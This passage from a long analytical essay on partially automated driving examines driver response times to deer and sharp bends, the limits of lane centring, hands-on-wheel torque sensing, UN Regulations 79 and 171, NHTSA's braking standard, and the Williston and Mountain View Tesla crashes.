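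Newer work has not settled the matter. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review, gives the same range and the same mean of 2.72 seconds, so it does not independently confirm them. It emphasises that times measured in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators, which is a problem because only five of the 129 studies used a real car. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) draws on recordings of ordinary driving and cites a second result from Eriksson and Stanton, that drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds when nothing was urgent. Few of them would have taken 25 seconds to respond to a deer, but the spread supports Eriksson and Stanton's case for publishing whole distributions.

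None of this shows how much time a driver saves by keeping hands on the wheel. Zhang and colleagues left out experiments that required participants to keep at least one hand on it. If the driver means to brake for the deer, the position of the right foot may matter more.

### Manual drivers hit deer too

Drivers also hit deer in cars without automation, so a collision with the automation on does not show that the automation caused it. If the deer stepped out less than 97 metres ahead, the driver in the example would have hit it when driving manually too, though possibly at a lower speed. A fair comparison would also count the animals that the car braked for when the driver had not seen them.

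This objection is right about many individual crashes, but it does not show that the driver is a reliable backup for the system. If a manual driver could not have stopped either, making the supervising driver responsible for avoiding the deer protects nobody, even if that driver does everything right.

Many countries have long required drivers to travel slowly enough to stop within the distance they can see to be clear, which American lawyers call the "assured clear distance ahead" rule. Suppose a car's headlights reveal a deer in the lane only when it is 60 metres away. A driver who hits it at 100 km/h was going too fast to stop within that distance, even if nobody could have braked sooner. The driver had only about two seconds to react, but could have avoided the crash by choosing a lower speed a minute earlier.

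The rule works less well for a deer that comes out of the trees. A driver may see 300 metres of empty road and be able to stop well within that distance, yet a deer can still appear 60 metres ahead. To be safe from that, people would have to drive past every wood as though a deer were about to run out. Warning signs, dusk and thick roadside cover are good reasons to slow down, but few drivers will do 59 km/h for an hour on a road with a 100 km/h limit, and those who do may endanger the traffic behind them.

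Stopping distance includes the distance covered during the driver's response time, so a supervising driver must travel more slowly to obey the same rule. In the example, a driver with direct control can obey it at 73 km/h when the visible distance is 60 metres, while a supervising driver must slow to 59 km/h. With the 1.8-second response time from the meta-analysis, that speed is about 68 km/h. A driver cannot know which speed applies. Volvo makes the driver responsible for travelling "at the appropriate speed", which is reasonable advice but leaves the driver to work out how much slower their reactions have become.

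### What cars do about large animals

The automatic system in the example detects the deer at once and brakes as hard as it can. Real systems are much weaker. Volvo has sold cars with Large Animal Detection, which is part of its emergency braking system, City Safety. Volvo's *Subfunctions for City Safety* lists the most that automatic braking can reduce the car's speed for each kind of obstacle.

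| Obstacle | Maximum reduction in speed |
|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead | 60 km/h |
| Cyclist | 50 km/h |
| Pedestrian | 45 km/h |
| Large animal | 15 km/h |

A car that began at 100 km/h would therefore still hit a large animal at 85 km/h or more, slightly faster than if the driver had braked after 1.5 seconds. Volvo presents the function as a way to soften the impact, and it works best above 70 km/h. The car first warns the driver, then strengthens the driver's braking if it is too weak, and brakes by itself last. A warning that comes early enough may help more than the automatic braking.

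The camera also has to recognise the animal. According to Volvo's *Detection of obstacles with City Safety*, it does this best when the animal is side-on, has a clear outline, and is standing still or walking slowly. It can work in the dark if the headlights light the animal. It cannot detect animals that are partly hidden, facing towards or away from the car, or running. Volvo's examples of large animals are elk and horses. The camera cannot detect a deer that bolts from behind a hedge, because the deer is first hidden and then running. Such a deer also gives a human driver the least time to react.

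Polestar, formerly a Volvo subsidiary brand, gives similar warnings. It says in *Obstacle detection with assistance at risk of collision* that its system can detect large animals crossing the road, but that the warning and braking may come late or not at all. Both manufacturers add that the driver is always responsible for driving correctly. These are the manufacturers' own descriptions, and they show how little the companies are willing to promise. On a real road, a system may do better or worse than its manual describes.

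Manufacturers have good reasons to put vehicles and people first. Cars have lights, flat backs and predictable movements, and hitting a pedestrian is worse than hitting most animals. So when a deer is on the road, "only the machine can stop" is often true only of a system that reacts to animals, which nobody has yet put in the car.

### The American braking standard

Regulators have made a similar choice. In 2024 NHTSA issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, the emergency braking rule that will apply to most new American passenger vehicles. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* requires systems to detect and react to vehicles ahead and pedestrians, so a car could meet both requirements and still not brake for a deer. For pedestrians, the systems must operate at up to 73 km/h, and the tests include darkness. The agency estimated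 that the rule would save at least 362 lives a year.

The standard might help with deer indirectly. A car that can find a pedestrian on a dark road and brake hard probably has most of the equipment it needs to do the same for an animal. NHTSA expected manufacturers to comply mainly by improving software, with only about 5% of vehicles needing a second sensor. The car would still have to recognise the animal reliably without braking for shadows and bushes. The same difficulty led Ford to ignore stationary cars at high speed.

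Even the requirements to brake for vehicles and pedestrians may take effect later than planned. The compliance date for large manufacturers is September 2029, but on 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving it to September 2031. The public will have 60 days to comment once the proposal appears in the Federal Register. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* reports that in preliminary tests, 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. Human drivers also have trouble avoiding deer in those conditions. The agency is also asking for evidence about false braking.

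Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a safety group, called the proposed extension "an unnecessary delay" that endangers everyone on the road (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). Even before the proposal, litigation and a government freeze had left manufacturers unsure whether the rule would take effect, when, and in what form, according to a law firm's note from April (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*).

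Nearly every new American car already has some form of emergency braking. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) announced on 2 December that 20 manufacturers had fulfilled a voluntary promise to fit it to nearly all vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds. The promise covered braking only at speeds up to 40 km/h, and according to NHTSA, the vast majority of deaths, injuries and property damage happen at higher speeds. A buyer who sees "automatic emergency braking" on a list of features therefore learns almost nothing about how the car, travelling at 100 km/h, will respond to a deer.

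### Recorded strikes and near misses

In October 2024 the owner of a Tesla Model 3 posted a dashcam video of the car hitting a deer at full speed at night, and said that Full Self-Driving was on. Futurism's *Guy whose Tesla just obliterated an animal* reports that the car did not slow down before the impact and, by the owner's account, kept driving afterward as if nothing had happened. The owner was surprised because the car had been making "a dozen of false stops every day". If that is accurate, its frequent braking when nothing was there would have been a poor guide to whether it would brake for a deer.

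Commentators disagreed about whether a person could have done better. The Drive's *Watch Tesla's Full Self-Driving Just Flat Out Fail to See a Deer* noted that nobody in the car intervened before the impact, and said an attentive driver might have avoided the deer by braking or steering. InsideEVs' *'Neck Still Hurts'* said the deer had its back to the car and was difficult to see until the last moment, in which case a human may not have been able to stop either. The video alone cannot settle this, because compression can hide an animal that a person in the car could have seen.

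*Tesla FSD Fails to Detect Deer, Raises Safety Concerns* (2024), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, treats the strike as a malfunction, which suggests that something broke and should be repaired. Under J3016 the strike might not count as a system failure, since the standard's definition excludes lapses that come from the design limits of a Level 2 feature. If the system was working as designed, the better question is whether Tesla should have allowed its use on a dark road with deer about. The Drive argues that the car should block the system in conditions it cannot handle safely.

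In another owner's video, from a highway near Calgary, a Tesla on Full Self-Driving was travelling at about 70 mph at night when a deer ran out from the left. Notebookcheck reports that the car detected the danger within a split second and braked briefly, and the deer passed in front of it and ran off unharmed. Brief braking was enough because the car only had to reach the deer's path a little later, and a short response time helps most in such cases.

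Two videos cannot show how often either outcome happens, especially since owners post the most dramatic ones. Official American crash data are also of limited help. NHTSA's *Summary Report* (2022) describes an order that required manufacturers to report a Level 2 crash if it involved a death, a trip to hospital, an air bag, a tow-away or a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian. A deer strike that only dented the bonnet did not qualify. Manufacturers could also miss crashes when their cars did not transmit data, and they did not have to report how far their cars had travelled, so the reports alone are not enough to calculate a crash rate.

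*Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4* (Palit, Kumarasamy and Osman, 2025) studies more than 2,500 crash reports. The reports record what each car hit, with animals among the possible answers. They also record the lighting and the car's speed before the crash. To work out whether a supervising driver could have stopped, an investigator would also need to know how far away the animal was when it first became visible.

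## A sharp bend: when lane centring reaches its limit

A driver usually sees a bend several seconds before reaching it, which is more warning than they would get with a deer, but they cannot tell whether the lane centring will steer all the way round. If it doesn't, the car starts to leave its lane at once, and braking alone will not bring it back. This is the strongest case for keeping hands on the wheel, because the driver has to steer to correct the car's path, and even a tenth of a second's delay matters.

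### How lane centring follows a bend

A camera behind the windscreen detects the lane markings ahead. Software estimates how sharply the lane curves and where the car is within it, then calculates a steering angle. A motor turns the steering, and the cycle repeats many times a second. Adaptive cruise control handles the speed separately. If it is set to 100 km/h and does not slow for bends, it will hold that speed into a curve that the lane centring cannot follow.

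This can go wrong in several ways, and only some of them come with a useful warning.

| Cause | What the car does | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| The markings disappear, for example over the crest of a hill | Stops steering, or wanders in search of the lane | Sometimes, often only as the steering stops |
| The software follows the wrong line | Steers smoothly out of the lane | None, because the software has not detected a mistake |
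| The bend needs more steering force or lateral acceleration than the system may use | Keeps steering but runs wide | Often none until the car has crossed the line |
| The car leaves the roads on the system's map | Ends hands-free steering | Possible in advance, because the map shows where the approved road ends |
| The driver turns the wheel | Yields, pauses or switches off | Usually a message or sound afterwards |

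A driver's steering correction can cause trouble because cars respond to it differently. In Volkswagen's Travel Assist, the automatic steering goes into standby and resumes when the driver has finished. When IIHS, the American insurers' safety institute, tested Teslas in 2018, the automatic steering stayed off until the driver switched it on again, so the car would no longer steer itself if the driver nudged the wheel halfway round a bend and then let go.

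### Speed, radius and the missing acceleration

To follow a curve, a car must accelerate sideways, towards the inside of the bend. On a flat road the amount depends only on its speed and the radius of the curve:

lateral acceleration = speed² / radius

At 100 km/h (27.8 m/s), a bend with a radius of 250 metres needs 3.1 m/s². If the steering provides less than that, the car drifts towards the outside:

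drift = ½ × missing acceleration × time²

This approximation assumes that the car starts parallel to the lane and that the shortfall is constant, which is reasonable for the first second or two. Suppose the side of the car is 0.8 metres from the lane line.

| What the system does at 100 km/h | Missing acceleration | Time until the car crosses the line | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops steering at once | 3.1 m/s² | 0.7 s | 20 m |
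| Fades out evenly over one second | Rises to 3.1 m/s² | 1.2 s | 32 m |
| Keeps steering, but with at most 2 m/s² | 1.1 m/s² | 1.2 s | 34 m |
| Keeps steering, but with at most 3 m/s² | 0.09 m/s² | 4.3 s | 120 m |

At about 80 km/h the bend requires an acceleration of only 2 m/s², so the system with the 2 m/s² limit would have kept the car in its lane. The required acceleration is proportional to the square of the speed, so slowing by a fifth reduces it by more than a third.

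None of this brings the tyres near their limit. The car in the deer example could brake at 7 m/s², and tyres with that much grip can provide roughly the same acceleration sideways. A person steering by hand could easily take this bend at 100 km/h. The lane centring fails there because someone has limited how hard it may steer.

### Who sets the limit

For many cars, the limit on lateral acceleration comes from United Nations Regulation 79, which covers steering equipment and applies in Europe and elsewhere. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* (Paula, Bauder and colleagues, 2023) gives this limit as 3 m/s², which allows speeds up to 99 km/h in the 250-metre bend. A particular system may be set below this maximum and run wide at a lower speed.

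The same number appears in ISO 11270, *Intelligent transport systems — Lane keeping assistance systems (LKAS)*. Its example values are 3 m/s² for lateral acceleration and 5 m/s³ for how quickly that acceleration may build up, so a system at both limits needs 0.6 seconds to reach 3 m/s². The standard also requires the steering to fade out smoothly when the assistance ends. It covers lane keeping assistance, which intervenes briefly, not continuous lane centring. ISO says that lane keeping systems do not prevent lane departures and that responsibility always stays with the driver.

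A low limit prevents a system that follows the wrong line from swerving violently, and it lets the driver overpower the steering. But it also makes the car run wide on some bends. In 2021 a UN working party considered amending the maximum lateral acceleration in Regulation 79. According to minutes on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, the experts from France, Britain and the European Commission supported the amendment. The Dutch expert objected that it could lead to overreliance and to confusion about which mode the car is in, and the working party put the proposal on hold. The objection has some force, because a higher limit would let the car manage more bends and leave the driver less prepared for one it cannot manage.

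The limit works on the road as the formula predicts. In *Characterizing and Comparing the ADS Maneuver Execution Subsystem Performance of Two Vehicles*, a Virginia Tech study of two automated vehicles, one was limited to 3.5 m/s² of lateral acceleration and turned wide whenever its speed and the bend's radius required more.

### Road tests on curves and hills

The most detailed public test of lane centring on bends dates from 2018, when IIHS drove five cars repeatedly round three curves, with radii of about 400 to 600 metres, and over three hills.

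| Car | Curves: stayed in lane | Curves: crossed the line | Curves: switched off | Hills: stayed in lane | Hills: crossed the line | Hills: switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3 | 18 of 18 | 0 | 0 | 17 of 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Tesla Model S | 17 of 18 | 1 | 0 | 5 of 18 | 12 | 0 |
| Mercedes-Benz E-Class | 9 of 17 | 2 | 1 | 15 of 18 | 1 | 1 |
| Volvo S90 | 9 of 17 | 8 | 0 | 9 of 16 | 2 | 4 |
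| BMW 5 Series | 3 of 16 | 3 | 9 | 0 of 14 | 6 | 7 |

In the remaining runs the car touched the line without crossing it.

These bends were not sharp. The tightest requires about 1.6 m/s² of lateral acceleration at 90 km/h, roughly half the ceiling in Regulation 79, so that ceiling does not explain why three of the five cars struggled. IIHS concluded that their systems did not steer enough by themselves. On the hills, the cars could no longer detect the lane markings beyond the crest. The Model S swerved left and right until it found the lane again, and rarely warned the driver to take over. It had performed almost perfectly on the curves, so a driver who had learned to trust it there would have been poorly prepared for a hill.

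Later tests covered more miles but did not isolate curves. *Active Driving Assistance* (2020), from the American motoring organisation AAA, assessed five more cars. A summary by the US Department of Transportation reports a problem about every 8 miles in ordinary driving, or every seven or eight minutes at motorway speed, mostly with lane keeping. All the systems stayed in the lane on fresh tarmac with clear markings.

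*Humans intervened every 9 minutes in AAA test of driver assists*, a news report, describes a more recent test in traffic. Lane centring was inadequate once every 11.3 miles, and the driver had to intervene in 72% of those cases. The cars averaged only about 21 mph, so this distance is not comparable with the earlier figure of 8 miles. The hands-free systems needed an intervention every 7.2 miles and the hands-on systems every 2.3 miles. Manufacturers allow hands-free driving in their more advanced systems, so this difference doesn't show that taking one's hands off the wheel makes the car steer better.

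The best recent evidence on tight bends comes from drives that Paula and colleagues made before their experiment. They took a Volkswagen with Travel Assist and a Tesla with Autopilot along a winding country road the driver did not know. In tight curves, the cars could cross into the oncoming lane because of the limit on lateral acceleration. The message telling the driver to take over the steering appeared only about a second after the car had crossed the centre line.

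### Silent steering failures in the simulator

Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, studied what happens when the steering goes wrong without warning. Twenty people supervised a simulated car on a bend with a radius of 80 metres, at a constant 8 m/s (about 18 mph). During each 15-second run, the automation began to turn slightly too much or too little. The researchers used 28 versions of this failure. The most severe would have taken the car off the road in 2.2 seconds and the mildest in almost 20. Participants kept their hands loosely on the moving wheel and pulled a paddle behind it to take over. Each did 96 runs while only supervising and 96 while also counting letters in a stream of speech.

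The drivers left the road in only 0.25% of runs. The equation that Mole and colleagues fitted to the results implies that they took about 1.1 seconds on average to respond to the most severe failure, and 2.7 seconds to respond to one that left them 4.7 seconds. Drivers used about two thirds of any extra time they had. Counting letters made them respond about 0.1 seconds later and turn the wheel about 12% less.

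Mole and colleagues then applied their model to real roads. If a car stops steering at 60 mph on a rural bend with a 500-metre radius, it leaves the lane in 1.6 seconds. At 70 mph on a motorway curve with a 2,000-metre radius, it takes 2.7 seconds. The drift formula gives the same times for a car treated as a point in the middle of the lane, as it was in the experiment. But a real car has width, and if its side starts 0.8 metres from the line, a tyre crosses after about 1.1 seconds on the rural bend and 1.8 seconds on the motorway.

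When a failure leaves drivers two seconds to respond, the model predicts that 1.3% of responses would come too late, or 4.4% with the letter task. But the participants had met dozens of failures and were expecting another. Zhang and colleagues found in a meta-analysis that people respond about a second more slowly the first time they have to take over. With that second added, the model predicts that more than 75% of failures on the two example roads would end with the car outside the lane.

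That figure is projected, not measured. The rural bend is more severe than any failure in the experiment, and a simulator that does not move may slow people's reactions because they cannot feel the sideways forces they would feel in a car. Still, the figure shows how little margin a surprised driver has. It is also evidence against relying on touch alone, since these participants had their hands on the wheel throughout.

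### Thirty-one drivers in the oncoming lane

Paula and colleagues wanted figures that crash investigators could use in court, so they reproduced in a moving simulator what they had seen on the road. Their 32 participants drove 8.7 kilometres along a country road while the system steered faultlessly. They then reached a bend with a radius of 190 metres, which a system limited to 3 m/s² of lateral acceleration can follow only up to about 86 km/h. The car ran wide towards an oncoming vehicle 140 metres away.

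All 31 participants who were using the system crossed the centre line. They were in the oncoming lane for an average of 1.9 seconds and 40 metres. The warning came 0.35 seconds after the crossing, earlier than in the real cars, but by then the drivers had already realised from the car's position that they had to act. The remaining participant had little confidence in such systems and steered through the bend manually.

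Sixteen of the participants had experience with driver assistance and also read a sheet, based on the Volkswagen and Tesla manuals, that explained the system's limits and how to override it. They spent as long in the oncoming lane as the others. Drivers may know that a system can fail in tight bends, but to predict that it will fail in a particular one, they would have to know the limit, estimate the radius and do the calculation before the car turned in.

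Paula and colleagues conclude that a driver cannot meet the legal duty to take control immediately when such a system fails. The experiment supports this for a driver who waits until the failure is visible. Any participant could have braked or taken the wheel before the bend, as the distrustful one did, but after 8.7 kilometres without a fault they had little reason to. The manufacturer is in a better position to act early, because a car with a suitable map can compare its speed with the radius of the bend ahead, then slow down or warn the driver. Paula and colleagues recommend a warning before the bend, or at the latest 1.74 seconds ahead, the upper end of the response times they measured.

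### What hands on the wheel can save

When the car crossed the line, 29 of the 31 drivers had their hands on or between their knees. They took 0.37 seconds on average to begin moving their hands and another 0.44 seconds to reach the wheel and start steering. Paula and colleagues put the steering response, including the time to turn the wheel fully, at 1.18 to 1.74 seconds. They calculate that it would have been 0.84 to 1.2 seconds without the hand movement.

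The second range is calculated by subtraction because nobody in the experiment was gripping the wheel. Two drivers rested open hands on it, and they crossed the line too. Drivers spent part of the 0.44 seconds turning the wheel through its first five degrees, which a driver already holding it would also have to do. Earlier studies, including Gold, Damböck and colleagues' *Partially Automated Driving as a Fallback Level of High Automation*, put the delay at about 0.3 seconds. A saving of 0.3 to 0.4 seconds is therefore a fair estimate.

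An extra 0.4 seconds matters a lot in a bend, because drift grows with the square of time. If the system stops steering at 100 km/h in the 250-metre bend, the car drifts 1.5 metres in 1.0 second and 3.0 metres in 1.4 seconds. After 1.0 second it is 0.7 metres over the line, and after 1.4 seconds it is 2.2 metres over and entirely in the next lane. Holding the wheel would not have kept this driver in the lane, but it might have prevented a head-on collision.

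A driver who is holding the wheel may also notice the failure sooner. When a motor that has been pushing the wheel to the left suddenly stops, the hands feel the change before the eyes can see any drift. This applies best when the markings disappear and the steering cuts out. When the system reaches its acceleration limit, the motor keeps holding the wheel at an angle that is no longer sharp enough for the bend, and the wheel may feel normal. A smooth fade-out gives the driver more time but also makes the loss of steering harder to feel.

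Direct comparisons of hands-on and hands-off driving have found a much smaller difference than this reasoning suggests. In *Driving performance at lateral system limits during partially automated driving*, Naujoks, Purucker and colleagues (2017) cut the automated steering in a simulator and issued a take-over request at the same moment. Some drivers were allowed to take their hands off the wheel for up to 10 seconds at a time, and others for up to 120. Nobody in either group left the lane. However, most drivers kept touching the wheel even when they were allowed to let go, so the experiment mainly compared the two time limits rather than hands-on and hands-off driving.

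fka's *Level 2 hands-off* (2023), a set of studies by a German engineering firm for the country's car industry association, included unexpected lane drifts in a simulator. Drivers with a hands-on system hit the barrier in none of 77 drifts, and drivers with a hands-free system that monitored their gaze did so in one of 74. The firm found no systematic disadvantage in hands-free driving. With numbers this small, though, the difference could easily be chance. If the true rate in the hands-on group were 1%, there would still be almost an even chance of no collisions in 77 drifts. Hitting a barrier is also a much later failure than crossing a line, and the line is what matters on a road with oncoming traffic.

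Witt, Raisch and colleagues' *Evaluation of simulated Level 2 hands-free driving in real traffic* describes a test by BMW researchers on an Arizona highway. A safety driver in the passenger seat secretly made the car drift towards the hard shoulder, once with an urgent warning and later without one. The researchers did this only when the driver was attentive and no other vehicle was close. The 18 drivers whose videos survived began steering after 0.4 to 1.4 seconds. They were slower without the warning, even though that drift always came second, when they had reason to expect it. Every driver regained control, but several crossed the lane marking with one wheel, which on the outside of a country bend could have put that wheel in the path of a lorry.

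Attentive drivers whose hands are off the wheel when the steering drifts can therefore often correct it, provided there is some spare road beside them. Having hands on the wheel matters most where there is no spare road. A driver who shares the steering with the car, rather than just resting both hands on the wheel, should be able to correct a drift even sooner, because they are already steering when it begins.

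A "hands-on" system does not ensure even light contact with the wheel. The one that Paula and colleagues modelled was officially hands-on, but it allowed 15 seconds without touching the wheel before the first reminder. This allowed 29 of its 31 users to enter a sharp bend with their hands in their laps.

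## What a hands-on-wheel requirement measures

A hands-on-wheel requirement is mostly a timer. The timer starts when the car stops sensing hands on the wheel, and the car warns the driver when it runs out. A system can therefore count as "hands-on" and still let people enter a sharp bend with their hands in their laps. Whether the requirement helps anyone avoid an obstacle depends on what the car senses and how much that reveals about the driver.

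### Torque and touch

Many cars detect hands by measuring torque, the twisting force that a hand applies to the steering wheel. Electric power steering already needs a torque sensor to work out how much help to give, so using the same sensor to detect hands costs little. The NTSB lists a torque sensor among the equipment of the 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E.

Torque is not the same as contact. Suppose each hand pulls down on its own side of the wheel:

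torque = (force of right hand − force of left hand) × radius of the wheel

If one hand hangs from the right side of a wheel with a 19-centimetre radius and pulls down with 5 newtons, about the weight of half a litre of water, the torque is 0.95 newton-metres. If the left hand also pulls down equally hard on the other side, the two torques cancel. On a straight road, a driver who holds the wheel evenly with both hands may therefore get a warning to hold the wheel, while a driver with one hand dangling from it does not. A rough road can also shake the wheel enough to register as a hand. Manufacturers can have the software ignore small torques, but it will then miss light grips more often.

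A capacitive rim has a conductive layer under its surface. A hand changes how much electric charge the layer can hold, so the car can detect a light touch that produces no torque. This prevents most false warnings on straight roads. But thick gloves or a wheel cover can hide a hand, and moisture or another part of the body can register as one. Even when the rim detects contact correctly, it may count as a hand a few resting fingers that could not turn the wheel quickly.

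People can also deliberately fool hand sensors. 法治日报 described a criminal case in which a man in China did this before falling asleep in a moving car.

### How long a driver can let go

In hands-required mode, the Mach-E waits 15 seconds after it stops sensing torque on the steering wheel before showing a visual alert on the instrument panel. At 70 mph, the car travels about 470 metres in that time. The alerts escalate if it still senses no torque. In hands-free mode, the driver needs to apply torque only to switch the system on. A camera checks the driver's gaze in both modes.

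United Nations rules, which apply in Europe and many other countries but not in the United States, limit how long each stage can last. Regulation 79 covers the older kind of lane centring. Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers Level 2 systems that go beyond what Regulation 79 permits. The table shows the maximum time allowed between the driver letting go and each step. Its figures for Regulation 171 come from the original text of UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024).

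| Step | Regulation 79 | Regulation 171, original text |
|---|---|---|
| Visual warning | 15 s | 5 s, or 10 s if the driver is watching the road |
| Sound or vibration added | 30 s | 15 s, or 20 s |
| Final step | System switches off by 60 s | Car starts bringing itself to a stop by 25 s, or 30 s |
| Distance travelled by then at 100 km/h | 1.7 km | 0.7 km, or 0.8 km |

At the final step under Regulation 79, a driver who has fallen asleep is left in a car that nobody is steering. Regulation 171 instead requires the car to stop safely, and if this happens more than once, the driver can't use the system again until they next start the car.

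Even five seconds is far longer than a driver has in an emergency. In the 250-metre bend described earlier, a car at 100 km/h crosses the line 0.7 seconds after the steering stops. The warning cannot get the driver's hands back on the wheel in that time. It can help only by changing what the driver does beforehand, for example if people hold the wheel most of the time to avoid the annoying reminders.

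Official tests check that the warnings appear. GlobalAutoRegs describes a proposed change to the Regulation 79 tests that would end the high-speed test at the first visual warning, because the low-speed test already checks the whole warning sequence. That is a sensible way to test a warning, but it does not show whether a driver who has just received one can avoid an obstacle.

### From torque to understanding

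To conclude from steering torque that the driver will deal with a hazard, we have to infer that a hand is on the wheel, that the hand is ready to steer, that the driver is watching the road, and that the driver understands that the car will not deal with the hazard itself.

The first inference is the most reliable, despite the errors described above, and a capacitive rim makes it more so. The second is weaker. UNECE allows a system to require up to 50 newtons of force at the wheel before the driver can override it, ten times the force of the dangling hand in the example. That hand would meet a torque sensor's threshold, but the driver might have to tighten their grip or bring up the other hand before they could swerve. The driver may instead need to brake for a broken-down car or a deer, and sensors in the steering wheel can't detect where their right foot is.

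Having hands on the wheel is poor evidence of where a driver is looking. Drivers of ordinary cars read messages with one hand on the wheel, and lane centring makes this easier because the car no longer drifts when they look down. A driver can also cancel a reminder by tugging the wheel without looking up.

The last inference can fail even when the others hold. A driver who has watched their car slow for traffic all morning may see a stationary car ahead and expect their own to slow again. In test-track experiments, some drivers hit an obstacle with their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road. No current sensor can detect this expectation directly, and UNECE acknowledges that driver monitoring is "currently not capable of directly assessing cognitive disengagement".

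If each of the four inferences were correct nine times out of ten when the previous one was correct, all four would hold only 66% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). The real rates are unknown and probably vary with the road and the driver, but a sensor that detects hands almost perfectly would improve only the first inference.

Conversely, a driver with no hands on the wheel may be paying close attention. In BMW's test on an Arizona highway, drivers with their hands off the wheel regained control every time the car drifted. A system that requires hands on the wheel would have warned these drivers, but not someone holding the wheel while reading a phone.

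### Williston and Mountain View

Two fatal Tesla crashes led American investigators to question whether torque on the steering wheel measures a driver's attention. Both cars were using Autopilot, which at the time monitored the driver only through the steering wheel.

On 7 May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a lorry turned left across the path of a Tesla Model S travelling at 74 mph. Neither the car nor its driver braked, and the car went under the trailer, killing the driver. The car's system was not designed to deal with traffic crossing its path, so avoiding the trailer was the driver's job. The NTSB found in its 2017 report that either driver could have seen the other in time to prevent the crash.

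Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip. The car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time, or about 1%. It displayed seven visual warnings, six of which escalated to a sound. Each time, the driver touched the wheel and Autopilot continued. The hands-on requirement worked as Tesla had designed it, but it let the driver go almost the whole trip without steering.

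The NTSB reasoned that driving is mainly visual and that a driver can touch the wheel without looking at the road. It called steering torque a poor surrogate for engagement and recommended that Tesla and five other manufacturers develop better ways to sense whether drivers are engaged. Tesla shortened the time before the warnings. This was a reasonable improvement if the problem was that drivers let go for too long, but it did not address the NTSB's objection to using torque to measure engagement.

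The second crash shows why that objection matters. On 23 March 2018, a Tesla Model X in Mountain View, California, followed the wrong lines where a motorway divided. It steered into the space between the two roads and hit a damaged crash barrier at about 71 mph, killing the driver. In the final minute, the car detected hands on the wheel three times, for a total of 34 seconds. It detected none in the last six seconds, which was roughly when it was heading for the barrier.

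Autopilot detected this driver's hands on the wheel for more than half of the final minute, so by its measure the driver was far more engaged than the one in Williston. The last hands-on warning had come more than 15 minutes earlier. But the NTSB concluded in 2020 that the driver was probably distracted by a game on a mobile phone. Autopilot detected no hands in the last six seconds, though they may have been on the wheel, since the sensor could miss a light grip. Still, the car had no sign of a driver correcting the steering, and six seconds was too short for the system to issue another warning.

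The NTSB blamed the crash on the steering error and the distracted driver's failure to respond. It named Autopilot's ineffective monitoring of the driver's engagement as a contributing factor, and found that Autopilot's warnings came too late to prevent the crash. It also held that a manufacturer that relies on the driver to catch errors should have a better way of knowing whether the driver is watching.

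The two crashes show that a driver can comply with the requirement, or very nearly comply, and still miss a hazard that an attentive person would have seen. They do not show that the requirement is useless, because investigators do not examine the journeys on which a reminder made someone look up in time.

### What the requirement achieves

The clearest benefit of already holding the wheel is that the driver saves 0.3 to 0.4 seconds in a bend. The driver gets this benefit only if their hands are on the wheel when the system fails, and a requirement that allows 15 seconds with hands off cannot guarantee that. A driver who repeatedly touched the wheel for one second and let go for 15 would get no warning, despite holding it only about 6% of the time.

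The requirement is better at detecting drivers who have stopped responding altogether. A driver who has fainted may never respond to the reminders, and under Regulation 171 the car will then stop. A delay of 20 or 30 seconds may be acceptable here, because the car would otherwise continue for miles with nobody supervising it.

Hand sensing also works in the dark and when the driver wears sunglasses, and it needs no camera pointed at the driver's face. It may discourage two-handed tasks, such as typing on a laptop. It also reminds people that they are supposed to be driving, which is useful because many buyers believe they own a self-driving car. But a manufacturer or court is wrong to treat hands on the wheel as proof that the driver was able to respond.

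### Checking the eyes instead

The original text of Regulation 171 requires systems to check both the driver's hands and eyes. If the driver looks away for five seconds, the car must prompt them to look back at the road. A more intense warning follows within three seconds, and an instruction to take control within another five. If the driver still does not respond, the car must begin to stop no later than 18 seconds after they looked away. Looking at the dashboard counts as looking away, but a glance at the road as short as 200 milliseconds can count as looking back. The regulation requires manufacturers to deal with repeated short glances away but does not specify exactly how.

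Regulation 171 also requires the car to do more of the work that Regulation 79 left to the driver. For example, the system must be able to slow down for bends, and the car must have emergency braking. These requirements may help a driver entering a sharp bend more than a reminder to hold the wheel would, because they leave the driver fewer failures to correct.

UN delegates have since relaxed the rules on keeping hands on the wheel. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024) summarises an adopted first set of amendments that lets some systems skip hands-on requests. A second set, adopted in June 2026, also covers systems that start manoeuvres by themselves. According to *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), by the campaign group European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), the car may overtake without the driver's confirmation. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel on motorways but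 not elsewhere. UN amendments take effect unless enough countries object within six months (European Commission, 2025), and the EU then has to publish them. The second set is therefore unlikely to apply before the end of 2026.

Supporters of the change rightly point out that drivers can see most hazards before they feel them, so a camera that shows the driver looking at the road provides more relevant evidence than a hand on the wheel. A driver who is holding the wheel but looking at a phone cannot see a broken-down car ahead. Removing the hands-on request also ends the false warnings that torque sensors give drivers who are already holding the wheel.

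ETSC replies that looking towards the road does not guarantee that someone is mentally ready to act. It also argues that people become less attentive as systems improve, and that they are bad at supervising a machine for long periods and then intervening in a split second. The first point is correct, but it applies at least as strongly to hand sensing, so it is a better argument for keeping both checks than for preferring hand sensing to eye monitoring. Cameras can also fail in practice. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) reported in September that a US congressman had asked NHTSA whether Tesla's driver monitoring works.

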